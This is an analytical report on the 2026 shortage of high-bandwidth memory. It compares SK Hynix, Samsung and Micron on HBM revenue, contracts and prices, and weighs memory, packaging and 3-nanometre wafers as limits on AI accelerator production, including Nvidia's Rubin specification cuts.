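However, the export data have some odd features. Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's in September. Bernstein takes this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 is competitive, but not that its price is four times as high. The difference is so large that the two companies may be shipping different goods, perhaps finished stacks in one case and less finished parts in the other. SK Hynix also sent much more to Malaysia, which took 22% of all HBM exports that month. Its exports almost doubled from August to September, and it may not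 have booked all of the September shipments as third-quarter revenue.

Bernstein's result depends heavily on its second-quarter figures. Its growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level that quarter, with HBM revenue of $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix. Counterpoint put SK Hynix much further ahead, with 50% of the market to Samsung's 33%. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still leaves SK Hynix about 25% ahead of Samsung.

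Samsung's HBM revenue may have grown faster than Bernstein thinks, though. If HBM4 made up 60% of the $8.7 billion, it brought in $5.2 billion. HBM4 revenue had more than tripled, so it was below $1.8 billion in the second quarter. Bernstein's estimate would then mean that revenue from older HBM fell from at least $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. A drop of more than a quarter is possible if Samsung switched production lines to HBM4. But if revenue from older HBM had stayed the same, total HBM revenue would have grown by at least 67%. Growth of 67% would bring Samsung almost exactly level with SK Hynix, starting from Counterpoint's shares.

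The analyst Douglas Kim estimates that Samsung shipped nearly 50% more HBM bits than in the second quarter (cited in Bao, 2026, *Samsung Releases Preliminary Results*). If revenue rose by only 33%, the average price per bit would have fallen by about 11%. That would be strange in a quarter when Samsung was replacing HBM3E with the more expensive HBM4, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

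Samsung made a more modest claim than Bernstein, saying that its share of the HBM market had reached its share of the DRAM market, about 38%. If Micron kept the 18% it had in the second quarter, SK Hynix would have had 44%. For Samsung to lead with 38%, Micron's share would have had to rise above 24%.

In early November, Counterpoint expected Samsung to take first place in HBM in 2027, according to *China's CXMT Takes 9% of the DRAM Market* (Park, 2026). The Swiss bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41% of HBM bits that year and SK Hynix 39%. Samsung had probably closed most of the gap by the third quarter but not clearly overtaken SK Hynix. For AI companies, the ranking matters less than the fact that Samsung, which had trouble selling to Nvidia in 2024, now supplies it with large amounts of HBM4.

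### Micron

Micron's latest results cover the quarter to 3 September 2026. Revenue was $54.2 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, and the operating margin was 80.7%, according to *Micron's Fourth-Quarter Revenue Hits a Record* (Park, 2026). Micron said only that HBM revenue had grown faster than total revenue, which rose 31% from the previous quarter.

HBM brought in nearly $2 billion in the quarter Micron reported in September 2025, according to *Micron Technology, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. In June 2026, Micron said that HBM4 alone had brought in more than $1 billion since its launch, S&P Global (2026) reports.

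Market shares allow a rough estimate of Micron's more recent HBM revenue. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) lists Micron at 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, down from 21% in the first. Combined with Bernstein's figures for the two Korean makers, that share implies that Micron's HBM revenue was between $2.5 billion and $3.6 billion. Micron's total revenue in its nearest quarter was about $41 billion, so HBM was less than a tenth of its business. Its record profits therefore reflect ordinary memory much more than HBM.

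Micron gives no percentage for its HBM4 yield either. It began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March 2026 and said in June that production was growing about twice as fast as it had for 12-high HBM3E. The faster growth could come from higher yield, from starting more wafers, or from both.

Micron discloses the most about its contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements. Under these "take-or-pay" agreements, a customer has to pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. The table shows how the agreements grew over one summer. Its September figures come from *Micron Earnings Call* (Bao, 2026).

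| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreements | 16 | 26 |
| Revenue customers are committed to | $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |

In June the guarantees were about $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. In September Micron said the great majority was cash. Customers had therefore put up about a fifth of the value of the contracts in advance.

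Micron expects the agreements to cover more than 35% of its revenue up to 2030. HBM makes up less than a tenth of its revenue, so most of the covered revenue must come from other kinds of memory. Micron has signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply, while Samsung says it has sold all of its HBM for that year. Micron was slightly further along a year earlier, having agreed on price and volume for all of its 2026 HBM by December 2025, according to its call that month.

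### The three makers compared

The next table puts the main figures together. The DRAM revenues are TrendForce's, as reported in *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Rises 24.5%* (Park, 2026).

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| HBM revenue, July–September 2026 (Bernstein) | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | no estimate |
| DRAM revenue, July–September 2026 | $55.3 billion | $72.8 billion | $39.8 billion |
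| Start of HBM4 volume shipments | third quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Company's remarks on HBM4 yield | above plan, target raised (October 2026) | very high for the base die (October 2026) | improving faster than expected (May 2026) |
| Long-term agreements | 14 customers (October 2026) | 10 customers, 10 more in talks (October 2026) | 26 agreements (September 2026) |
| What they cover | over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity | over 35% of revenue up to 2030 |
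| HBM for 2027 | volumes and prices settled with main customers | sold out | mostly under contract |

The shares in the first row add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. The contract figures are hard to compare because SK Hynix and Samsung measure coverage in capacity, Micron measures it in revenue, and Samsung's percentage is a goal for 2030. The companies can't be ranked on yield from these remarks, because Samsung's covers only the base die, while SK Hynix and Micron compare yield with internal expectations.

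### HBM prices and ordinary memory prices

Rising prices are good evidence of scarcity because customers pay them. However, most published memory prices are for ordinary DRAM. HBM makers and their large customers usually agree on prices before the year starts, so HBM prices rise late when supply tightens.

Ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive. Counterpoint puts world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, and the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. The amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%, so Counterpoint attributes the boom to price instead of volume. Delivery times also point to a shortage. In September customers were waiting up to 52 weeks for large server DDR5 modules, instead of the usual six, according to *Samsung and SK Hynix Near 190 Trillion Won* (Kwon, 2026).

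The three companies report fewer numbers for HBM. SK Hynix and Micron say their HBM prices will be higher in 2027 than in 2026, while Samsung says only that its 2027 prices met its target. SK Hynix says the new prices will considerably narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and Micron says the same about its profit margins. Both statements imply that HBM, the memory that AI companies need most, was less profitable than ordinary DRAM in 2026.

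If Bernstein is right, HBM brought in about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter. The Korean broker KB Securities estimates that HBM takes up 33% of Samsung's DRAM capacity this year. On these figures, a unit of capacity would earn between three and four times as much making ordinary DRAM as making HBM. This is approximate, partly because wafers bring in revenue months after Samsung starts them. But it fits a trade ratio of about three, at which HBM would earn a third as much per wafer as DDR5 if both sold for the same price per gigabyte.

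At $15 per gigabyte, a 36 GB stack would cost about $550. A maker would have to charge about $1,640 per stack to earn as much per wafer as it does from ordinary DRAM, before the extra cost of stacking. Samsung may be moving towards such prices. According to a headline of 2 October 2026 that accompanies Bao's article, Samsung's price quotes for HBM4 are three times those for HBM3E, but large customers may have paid less than the quoted prices.

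SK Hynix moved capacity to ordinary DRAM when its HBM4 was late, and at 2026 prices it may have earned more that way. If HBM prices don't keep up with ordinary DRAM prices, makers have a reason to use fewer wafers for HBM even when AI companies are short of it. Long-term relationships with customers like Nvidia discourage this, as do the higher HBM prices that SK Hynix and Micron expect for 2027.

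TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and by 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM, which also suggests that HBM prices are rising. If HBM is about a tenth of DRAM revenue, the midpoints of these ranges imply that the average HBM price will rise by roughly 60% in one quarter. Most of that increase probably comes from SK Hynix and others selling more HBM4 and less HBM3E, which can raise the average even if the price of each product stays the same.

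Buyers don't profit from a belief in scarcity the way sellers do, so their evidence is useful here. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall to 71–72% in the following quarter. *Even Nvidia Can't Escape Cost Pressure* (Lee, 2026) links this fall to memory prices. Nvidia would hardly want to report lower margins to its investors, but the forecast covers all of its costs, so it can't show how much more the company pays for HBM.

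### How reliable the companies' statements are

Memory makers have good reasons to make supply sound scarce, because customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts, accept higher prices and pay deposits. Investors also like to hear that products are sold out. SK Hynix filed for a Nasdaq listing in June 2026, and its prospectus emphasised its first place in HBM and its partnership with Nvidia (Lee, 2026, *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*). These incentives affect which facts the companies present, but they don't make the companies' statements false.

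Duplicate orders distort suppliers' demand reports more than dishonesty does. A buyer that needs 100 units but expects suppliers to fill only half of each order may order 100 from each of two suppliers. Each supplier then honestly reports strong demand, but together they count 200 units. If supply improves, the buyer cancels the extra orders and demand seems to collapse, although the buyer's needs haven't changed.

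Counterpoint raised its forecast for the rise in DRAM prices in the third quarter of 2026 from 5–10% to 10–20% because customers were ordering ahead of time. TrendForce reported that North American cloud companies also ordered more server memory after they finished negotiating their long-term agreements. These companies may have needed more than they had planned, or they may have been stockpiling. Price data alone can't show which, because both push prices up.

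Deposits and take-or-pay terms make duplicate orders expensive because customers have to pay for memory they don't need. Micron's $150 billion in commitments is therefore much better evidence of demand than SK Hynix's statement about requests. About three-quarters of the revenue Micron expects from its agreements has a set pricing framework, mostly with a minimum and a maximum price, and Micron and its customers renegotiate the rest at market prices. Price limits also protect buyers, and TrendForce estimates that they apply to about half of all DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026.

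Reported revenue is harder to exaggerate than demand, because auditors check it and it has to match payments from customers. Quarterly numbers are less certain than annual ones. SK Hynix noted that its third-quarter figures were preliminary and that its outside auditors hadn't finished reviewing them. But operating margins were about 80% at both SK Hynix and Micron, so only an enormous correction would change the conclusion that supply is scarce. Companies don't earn such margins on memory when customers can easily buy it elsewhere. The companies report HBM and ordinary DRAM revenue together, so the figures don't show how much of the scarcity is in each.

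Judging by a few past statements, the makers seem better at estimating demand than at predicting when a new product will be ready. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that its memory was "virtually sold out" through 2026, and the steep rise in prices since then suggests that it was right. Samsung correctly forecast that HBM4 sales would triple, but only one quarter ahead, when it probably already had the orders. SK Hynix's timetable for HBM4 was too optimistic by more than half a year. A forecast of HBM supply should therefore allow for delays, particularly for HBM4E.

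Some outside analysts are less confident than the makers. On 17 November, Lee Hong-gyu (2026) reported in *SemiAnalysis Sharply Cuts AI Chip and HBM Forecasts* that SemiAnalysis had lowered its expectations for both. A lower forecast for HBM shipments could reflect weaker demand, factories that can't deliver, or late accelerators.

Memory has also gone from shortage to surplus before. Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX* notes that SK Hynix was selling memory below cost in 2023, and a Morningstar analyst expects new factories to weaken the makers' power over prices again. The long-term agreements should soften a fall in prices, but customers signed them during a shortage. The agreements have not yet been through a downturn, so it is unclear whether customers would keep paying the minimum prices once cheaper memory was available.

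## Whether memory, packaging or logic limits AI chip production

Outsiders can also estimate HBM use from the accelerators themselves, because each one's data sheet lists its memory. The research institute Epoch AI does this for accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It applies the same method to advanced packaging and to logic wafers, from which TSMC cuts the processors. The estimates cover each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

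### Working back from chips to parts

Epoch AI first estimates how many accelerators each company shipped, mostly by dividing revenue by price. It then works out when factories used the parts. HBM goes into the package about eight weeks before a sale, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the HBM in each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It also adds chips that used parts but had not brought in revenue. These include 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which Nvidia made for China before US export rules stopped their sale in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly still had in stock at the end of that year.

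The number of accelerators then gives the amount of memory:

HBM used, in dollars = accelerators × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

The formula divides by packaging yield because the memory in a failed package is lost. One million B300s hold 288 million GB, but if 4% of packages fail, Nvidia needs 300 million GB to make them. At an assumed price of $12 per gigabyte, that memory costs $3.6 billion, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of world HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025. Similar formulas calculate how many logic wafers and packaging wafers a given number of accelerators requires.

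Epoch AI compares these amounts with its estimates of world supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by a price of about $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer and adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. For HBM, it starts from Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it takes analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

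Packaging capacity grew from about 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, for a total of roughly 645,000 wafers that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 of them, or 58%. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's figure of 192,000.

Epoch AI estimates the margin of error by running the calculation 10,000 times with different prices, yields and delays. This can't reveal an error in a source that every run uses, such as Micron's market total. Goldman Sachs gives a similar figure for 2025, $36 billion, but that figure may be based partly on the same company statements.

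### Packaging was tightest first, then memory

The table gives the results for the four companies together.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share of world supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
| Logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% |
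| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | no estimate |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI put HBM and packaging both above 90% and logic at about 12%. It assumed longer delays for logic and compared HBM use with a market of $31.6 billion instead of $35 billion. These changes are small compared with the gap between memory and logic. TrendForce's estimates of HBM use by the same four companies add up to 95%.

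Packaging was tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies took 98% and then 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the four companies' share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. But their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds throughout 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The B300 carries twice as much memory as the H200, and US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, who had stocked up before the ban. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that memory had replaced packaging as the bottleneck.

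HBM also became a larger part of what an accelerator costs to make. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%. If the costs of all other components are also wrong, in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. The rise is probably real, since an error in the price of packaging, for example, would affect both dates similarly. The rise doesn't show that HBM had become scarcer, because doubling a chip's memory increases its cost even at a constant price per gigabyte.

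### What a high share proves

A high share of HBM use doesn't prove a shortage. Hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM, so AI companies would take nearly all of it even in a glut. The loss of Chinese buyers also raised the four companies' share, although that loss alone would have left them more HBM to buy.

Epoch AI's shares for HBM and packaging are also hard to compare because it measures HBM supply by what the makers sold, but packaging supply by what TSMC had the capacity to package. Idle production lines would lower the packaging share but not the HBM share. The late-2025 shares, 97% for HBM and 84% for packaging, therefore don't show by themselves that memory was scarcer than packaging. Some of the remaining 16% of packaging went to other chip designers.

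The 97% figure also depends on how Nvidia's inventory is counted. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of this was unused HBM. Epoch AI counts about $1 billion of that HBM as consumption in the fourth quarter. Excluding that $1 billion would lower the four companies' share to about 88%. The $1.4 billion would have lasted Nvidia only about two weeks, so the company wasn't necessarily hoarding.

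Logic can be in short supply even when AI chips use a small share of it. TSMC's advanced lines were busy in 2025, although AI accelerators used only about a tenth of their output. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for existing wafer capacity, whereas more packaging or HBM required new capacity.

But the same argument partly applies to HBM, because it starts out on the same wafers as ordinary DRAM. HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026, based on figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). At a trade ratio of 3, that is a little over a fifth of the wafers. AI companies could try to outbid other customers for the rest, and Nvidia could afford to. It spent an estimated $13.4 billion on components in the last quarter of 2025, when its data-centre revenue was above $50 billion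 a quarter. But more money wouldn't immediately provide the equipment needed to make and fill HBM's vertical connections.

Prices and unmet orders are better evidence of a shortage than shares. HBM prices jumped in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, as Epoch AI notes, and Meta raised its plan by $10 billion partly for the same reason. Both figures cover every kind of component, including ordinary DRAM, so they don't show which one limited production.

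The limiting input is the one that would let factories finish more accelerators if they had slightly more of it. In late 2025 that was probably HBM. Memory makers had sold out, while packaging capacity had roughly doubled in a year and logic was available at a high price.

### 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

The limiting factor became less clear in 2026, because the main new accelerators all needed TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which until then had mostly made chips for phones and PCs. Nvidia moved to it with Rubin, Amazon with Trainium3 and Google with its recent TPUs. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they leave out the 5-nanometre family and include the CPUs and network chips that go with accelerators.

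Chiam and colleagues considered 3-nanometre wafers one of the biggest constraints, possibly the biggest, followed by memory. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC couldn't add machines because it lacked finished factory space for them.

Their figures also show roughly how much supply each industry could divert from consumer devices. If TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre smartphone wafers to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins in 2026. A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, which they put at nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That percentage ignores the trade ratio, but even a third of that amount could supply memory for about 4 million Rubins. Memory makers couldn't convert that many lines in a few months, and server makers would want much of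 the freed DRAM. Still, the gap between 700,000 and 4 million supports the view that logic was the harder limit for Rubin.

The supply of 3-nanometre wafers was not necessarily a tighter limit than memory for Nvidia as a whole. Blackwell chips use an older TSMC process, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of them than Rubins in 2026. A Blackwell B300 needs as many gigabytes of HBM as a Rubin. If Nvidia ran out of 3-nanometre wafers and made more B300s instead, it would soon need more memory.

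Reports from the rest of the year describe a continuing shortage of advanced wafers:

| Date | Report |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | TSMC makes 160,000–175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, still too few, and plans to raise prices by up to 15% |
| July 2026 | TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, calls the gap in advanced capacity far larger than outsiders imagine |
| September 2026 | 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS are all short |
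| November 2026 | Demand for advanced processes still exceeds capacity |
| December 2026 | Wei blames a shortage of chipmaking machines for the lack of extra wafers |

The June figures come from TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), and Wei's July remark comes from TechNews' *C.C. Wei on the AI Market* (2026). The later reports are Monica Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), DIGITIMES's *TSMC Seeks to Steady Confidence in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and Shilov's *Remember his face* (2026). Several of them rest on statements by TSMC or unnamed suppliers. Like the memory makers, TSMC gains from a reputation for being sold out, but it has less reason to say publicly that it is holding its customers back. Wei said in June that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Lisa Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

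TSMC's investment is stronger evidence than its remarks. On its October 2026 earnings call, it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. It also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Neither factory could relieve the shortage in 2026, but TSMC would be unlikely to add 3-nanometre capacity if it expected the shortage to be brief.

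Production had grown, but demand had grown faster. The monthly capacity in TechNode's report equals at least 480,000 wafers a quarter, while Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Prices are a poor way to compare the shortages of logic and memory. TSMC chooses which customers get its scarce wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder, so its prices can stay moderate during a severe shortage. It plans to raise them by up to 15%, while the average price of ordinary DRAM rose more than fourfold in the year to the third quarter.

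Analysts disagree about which component was scarcer. In July, Chuang (2026) argued in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck* that memory was. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 while logic supply became tighter, but its component estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show which was scarcer in 2026. Memory and 3-nanometre wafers were probably both limiting production in late 2026, with wafers the tighter limit for Rubin and memory at least as important for Blackwell.

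Packaging had become less of a problem, though Monica Chen still listed it as short in September. TrendForce (2026) expected the shortage to ease slightly by 2027 as TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity by more than 60%, and some customers had turned to Intel or to specialised packaging companies such as Amkor. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging around the wafers it will have, because packaging lines would stand idle without processors. A sudden increase in wafers could therefore make packaging scarce again.

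### From chips shipped to chips running

Finished accelerators need data center space and electricity before they can run. Epoch AI's broadest estimate of memory counts all AI chips shipped since 2022, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI puts their total memory bandwidth at 70 million TB/s, equivalent to about 21 million H100s, and estimates that the total grew by a factor of 4.1 a year.

To get this total, Epoch AI multiplies quarterly shipments from five designers, the four above and China's Huawei, by the bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimates when customers switched by fitting an S-shaped curve to six public clues, including that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s by the start of 2026. The 90% intervals are 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 for yearly growth. They reflect only uncertainty about which versions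 of certain chips customers bought, so the full uncertainty, including the number of chips, is probably larger.

Growth may already have slowed. The four US designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025. Even if they had bought none before 2024, their cumulative spending would have grown only 3.6-fold during 2025. Bandwidth could have grown faster than spending only if each dollar bought more of it, but a B300 has less bandwidth per gigabyte than an H100. The 4.1 figure is better read as an average since 2022 than as a current rate to project forward.

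The total also includes chips that customers have not yet installed, may never install or have already retired. Retirement matters little while bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year, because about three-quarters of it is less than a year old. Delays between shipment and first use matter more. If every chip took two months to enter use, about a fifth of the total would not yet be running, and if every chip took one month, about a tenth would not.

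The delay in putting new chips to use seems to be getting shorter for the largest buyers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. If electricity or buildings were their tightest limit, new chips should be waiting longer. But the figure covers only the first installations by the companies best able to plan ahead. Smaller operators may wait much longer for power.

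Huxiu's *AI Chip Shortage Spreads* (2026) also identifies data-centre power as the main limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production as the tightest from 2026. Chiam and colleagues likewise list power among the constraints that came before the silicon shortage. By contrast, the investor Tunguz's *The AI Bullwhip* (2026) describes shortages moving from chips and memory towards data-centre buildings, which he says now cost $20 billion per gigawatt. High construction costs show that buildings are in demand, but a company that pays them may still have to wait for chips.

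Rental prices can't show which of these explanations is right. Chiam and colleagues found in March that rents for Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, were still rising, and that every provider they asked had already committed its small clusters. Accelerators in operation were therefore scarce, but a shortage of power would raise rents just as a shortage of chips would.

A growing stock of uninstalled accelerators would be a clearer sign that power or construction had become the main limit, and would probably lead buyers to slow their orders. Buyers had not slowed their orders by November 2026, when NVIDIA reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

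## What happened where HBM ran short

In 2026 Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of its newest accelerator, Rubin, and tested much smaller memories for its successor, Rubin Ultra. Chinese companies had already lost legal access to advanced foreign HBM at the end of 2024. These two cases are the closest thing to natural experiments on an HBM shortage, but in both, other things changed along with the memory supply.

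### Rubin's lower bandwidth

Nvidia's bandwidth target for Rubin was 13 TB/s per GPU in March 2025, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Nvidia then raised it repeatedly, most recently by 10% at the CES trade show in January 2026, to about 22 TB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes that increase to competition with AMD's MI455X. The memory makers had trouble reaching 22 TB/s, and Windows Report expected early shipments to deliver closer to 20 TB/s. In October 2026 Nvidia published a final figure of 19.2 TB/s.

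Each Rubin still has eight stacks of 36 GB, so it uses as much memory as Nvidia had planned. Only the speed of each data wire changed, from about 10.75 gigabits per second to 9.375, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Adjusts the Specifications of Rubin GPUs* (2026). The new speed is still 17% faster than the 8 gigabits per second that JEDEC used to calculate its figure of 2,048 GB/s for an HBM4 stack. The target the memory makers missed was therefore well above the industry standard, and Nvidia had raised it partly to stay ahead of a competitor.

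A shortage of stacks could limit Rubin's speed as well as the number of Rubins sold, because some stacks run faster than others and a buyer who demands a higher speed has to reject more of them. Each stack would have had to deliver 2.75 TB/s for a Rubin to reach 22 TB/s. Samsung and Micron list higher speeds than that for their HBM4, while SK Hynix had trouble with its data signals in 2026. Nvidia publishes one speed for every Rubin, so the slowest approved supplier in effect sets it. Nvidia could perhaps have kept the 22 TB/s if it had been willing to sell fewer Rubins.

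Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Memory can't explain this 17% reduction, which is larger than the 13% cut in memory bandwidth, because NVLink doesn't use HBM. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia Breaks Its Silence on Vera Rubin's Specs* (2026), Nvidia told Wccftech that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. That would explain both cuts, but a company would also say this if its suppliers had fallen short, since Nvidia has little reason to criticise the firms it depends on for scarce memory.

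The eight-GPU system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, lost more. Its total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and its capacity from 2.3 to 2 TB, while the 72-GPU rack kept its full 20.7 TB, according to PCWPlus' *Nvidia Cuts Vera Rubin's Official Bandwidth Figures*. Slower wires alone would have left the smaller system with 154 TB/s and its full capacity. The new figures fit a GPU with seven working stacks instead of eight. Eight such GPUs would have 2.02 TB and 134 TB/s, which Nvidia could have rounded down.

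Using seven stacks instead of eight would save an eighth of the memory. It would also let Nvidia sell packages in which one of the eight stacks had failed, rather than waste a processor and seven good stacks. Either reason makes more sense when parts are scarce, but neither proves that HBM was the scarcest part. TecStudio also lists a small cut in arithmetic speed for training, from 280 to 270 petaflops. The 280 figure is eight times that of a single Rubin, so it presumably also describes the NVL8. A lack of memory wouldn't slow the arithmetic units, so limits on power or cooling may also have contributed.

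### Smaller memory for Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027. When Nvidia first presented it in 2025, the plan was 1 TB of HBM4E per GPU in 16 stacks (ifeng, *Nvidia Said to Be Testing Lower-Spec Rubin Ultra GPUs*, 2026). In August 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions with less memory. According to Kwon Seo-ah's *Nvidia Also Adjusts Specs Amid HBM Shortage* (2026), some had only 192 or 256 GB, less than the 288 GB in the standard Rubin.

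SemiAnalysis had already suggested a cut to Rubin Ultra's memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Some test versions used HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some had fewer than 16 stacks. Eight stacks of eight 3 GB dies, the size SK Hynix uses in its 12-layer HBM4, hold 192 GB. With the 4 GB dies in the HBM4E that SK Hynix has shown, they hold 256 GB. So the smaller versions probably have half as many stacks as the original design, and fewer dies in each.

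The drop from 1 TB to 192 GB may also look worse than it is. Nvidia showed the 1 TB version with four processor dies. If the test versions have fewer processor dies as well as fewer stacks, memory per processor die would fall by much less than four-fifths.

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed any of these accounts. When SemiAnalysis reported that the rack for Rubin Ultra had slipped to 2028, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware only that its "roadmap is intact". In August, Nvidia had not yet settled the final specifications. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described a move from 12-high to 8-high stacks. The best support so far comes from SK Hynix, which told investors on 28 October that some customers were making this change but didn't name them.

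TrendForce gives two reasons for the tests. It expects a general DRAM shortage in 2027 to leave fewer wafers for HBM, and it considers both the approval and the yield of 12-layer HBM4E uncertain. The second is a new-product problem that could occur even if wafers were plentiful. According to ifeng, TrendForce lists four versions under consideration: HBM4E and HBM4, each with 12 or 8 layers.

The purpose of an 8-high HBM4 version must be to save dies, money or both. If Nvidia only wanted to avoid the risk of moving to HBM4E, it could use 12-high HBM4, which all three makers already ship. Dropping from 12-high to 8-high gives up a third of the capacity without avoiding any major technical risk.

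SemiAnalysis offers a different explanation, summarised in Wallstreetcn's *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra Shrinks*. It argues that the cost of bandwidth, not capacity, limits inference. Going from 12 to 8 layers saves about a third of the DRAM dies without reducing bandwidth, which doesn't depend on the number of layers. On this view, the change improves the design, and Nvidia would have reason to make it even if it could buy all the HBM it wanted.

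But bandwidth already mattered in 2025, when Nvidia chose 1 TB. Since then, the main change has been in memory supply and price, so the SemiAnalysis explanation probably describes how Nvidia is adapting to scarcity rather than a separate cause. TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are also considering less HBM for their own next-generation AI chips, which makes a cause specific to Nvidia's design less likely.

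### What the changes do to token output

The step-time formula divides the data read by the bandwidth to get the time for one token. The table applies it to the same job as before, a 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit numbers handling tasks of 100,000 tokens each. The Rubin Ultra figures are based on an assumed 2.4 TB/s per stack, the speed of Rubin's stacks. HBM4E will probably be faster, which would raise the output of the versions that use it.

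| Accelerator | Capacity | Bandwidth | Tasks that fit | Tokens per second, each task | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, planned | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 | 78 | 1,010 |
| Rubin, final | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 13 | 68 | 880 |
| Rubin in the NVL8, if it has seven stacks | 252 GB | 16.8 TB/s | 11 | 67 | 740 |
| Rubin Ultra, as first announced | 1,024 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 58 | 38 | 2,180 |
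| Rubin Ultra, 256 GB version | 256 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 11 | 77 | 840 |
| Rubin Ultra, 192 GB version | 192 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 7 | 104 | 730 |

Rubin's lower speed reduces total output by 13%, but all 13 tasks still fit. An operator would need about 15% more GPUs to make up the loss. In the NVL8, output per GPU falls by 27% and two of the tasks no longer fit.

Short chats slow down as well. On the earlier example accelerator, a batch of 1,330 chats of 1,000 tokens each was barely compute-bound. Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast, so the same batch would need 11 ms for arithmetic and 15 ms for reading memory. Because more of Rubin's work is memory-bound, losing bandwidth slows it more than it would have slowed the older chip. Prefill would be barely affected.

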